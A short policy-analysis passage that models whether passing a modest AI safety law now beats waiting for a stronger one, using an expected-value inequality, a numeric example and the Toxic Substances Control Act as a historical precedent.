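M + r(V − M) > pV

M is the value of the modest law and V is the value of the stronger one. The chance of getting the stronger law later is r if the modest one passes and p if it doesn't.

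In a hypothetical example, the modest law is worth 3 and the stronger one 10. If champions wait, they have a 30 percent chance of passing the stronger law, so waiting is worth 3. If passing the modest law cuts that chance to 20 percent, passing it is worth 4.4. Waiting would be equally good only if passing the modest law cut the chance to zero. But if the modest law is worth only 2 and passing it cuts the chance to 5 percent, passing it is worth 2.4, so waiting is better.

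A law passed in 2027 would cover models that developers release before a stronger law could take effect. The example leaves out this reason to act sooner. But M could be negative if the modest law displaced stronger state rules.

Chemical regulation shows how long a weak law can last. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without new testing. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban most uses of asbestos under the law, but a federal court threw out most of the ban in 1991. Congress didn't substantially strengthen the law until 2016.

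Champions can reduce that risk with an expiry date like the one in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft. Incident reports would also give later sponsors evidence they now lack, especially if the law required the government to publish the reports.
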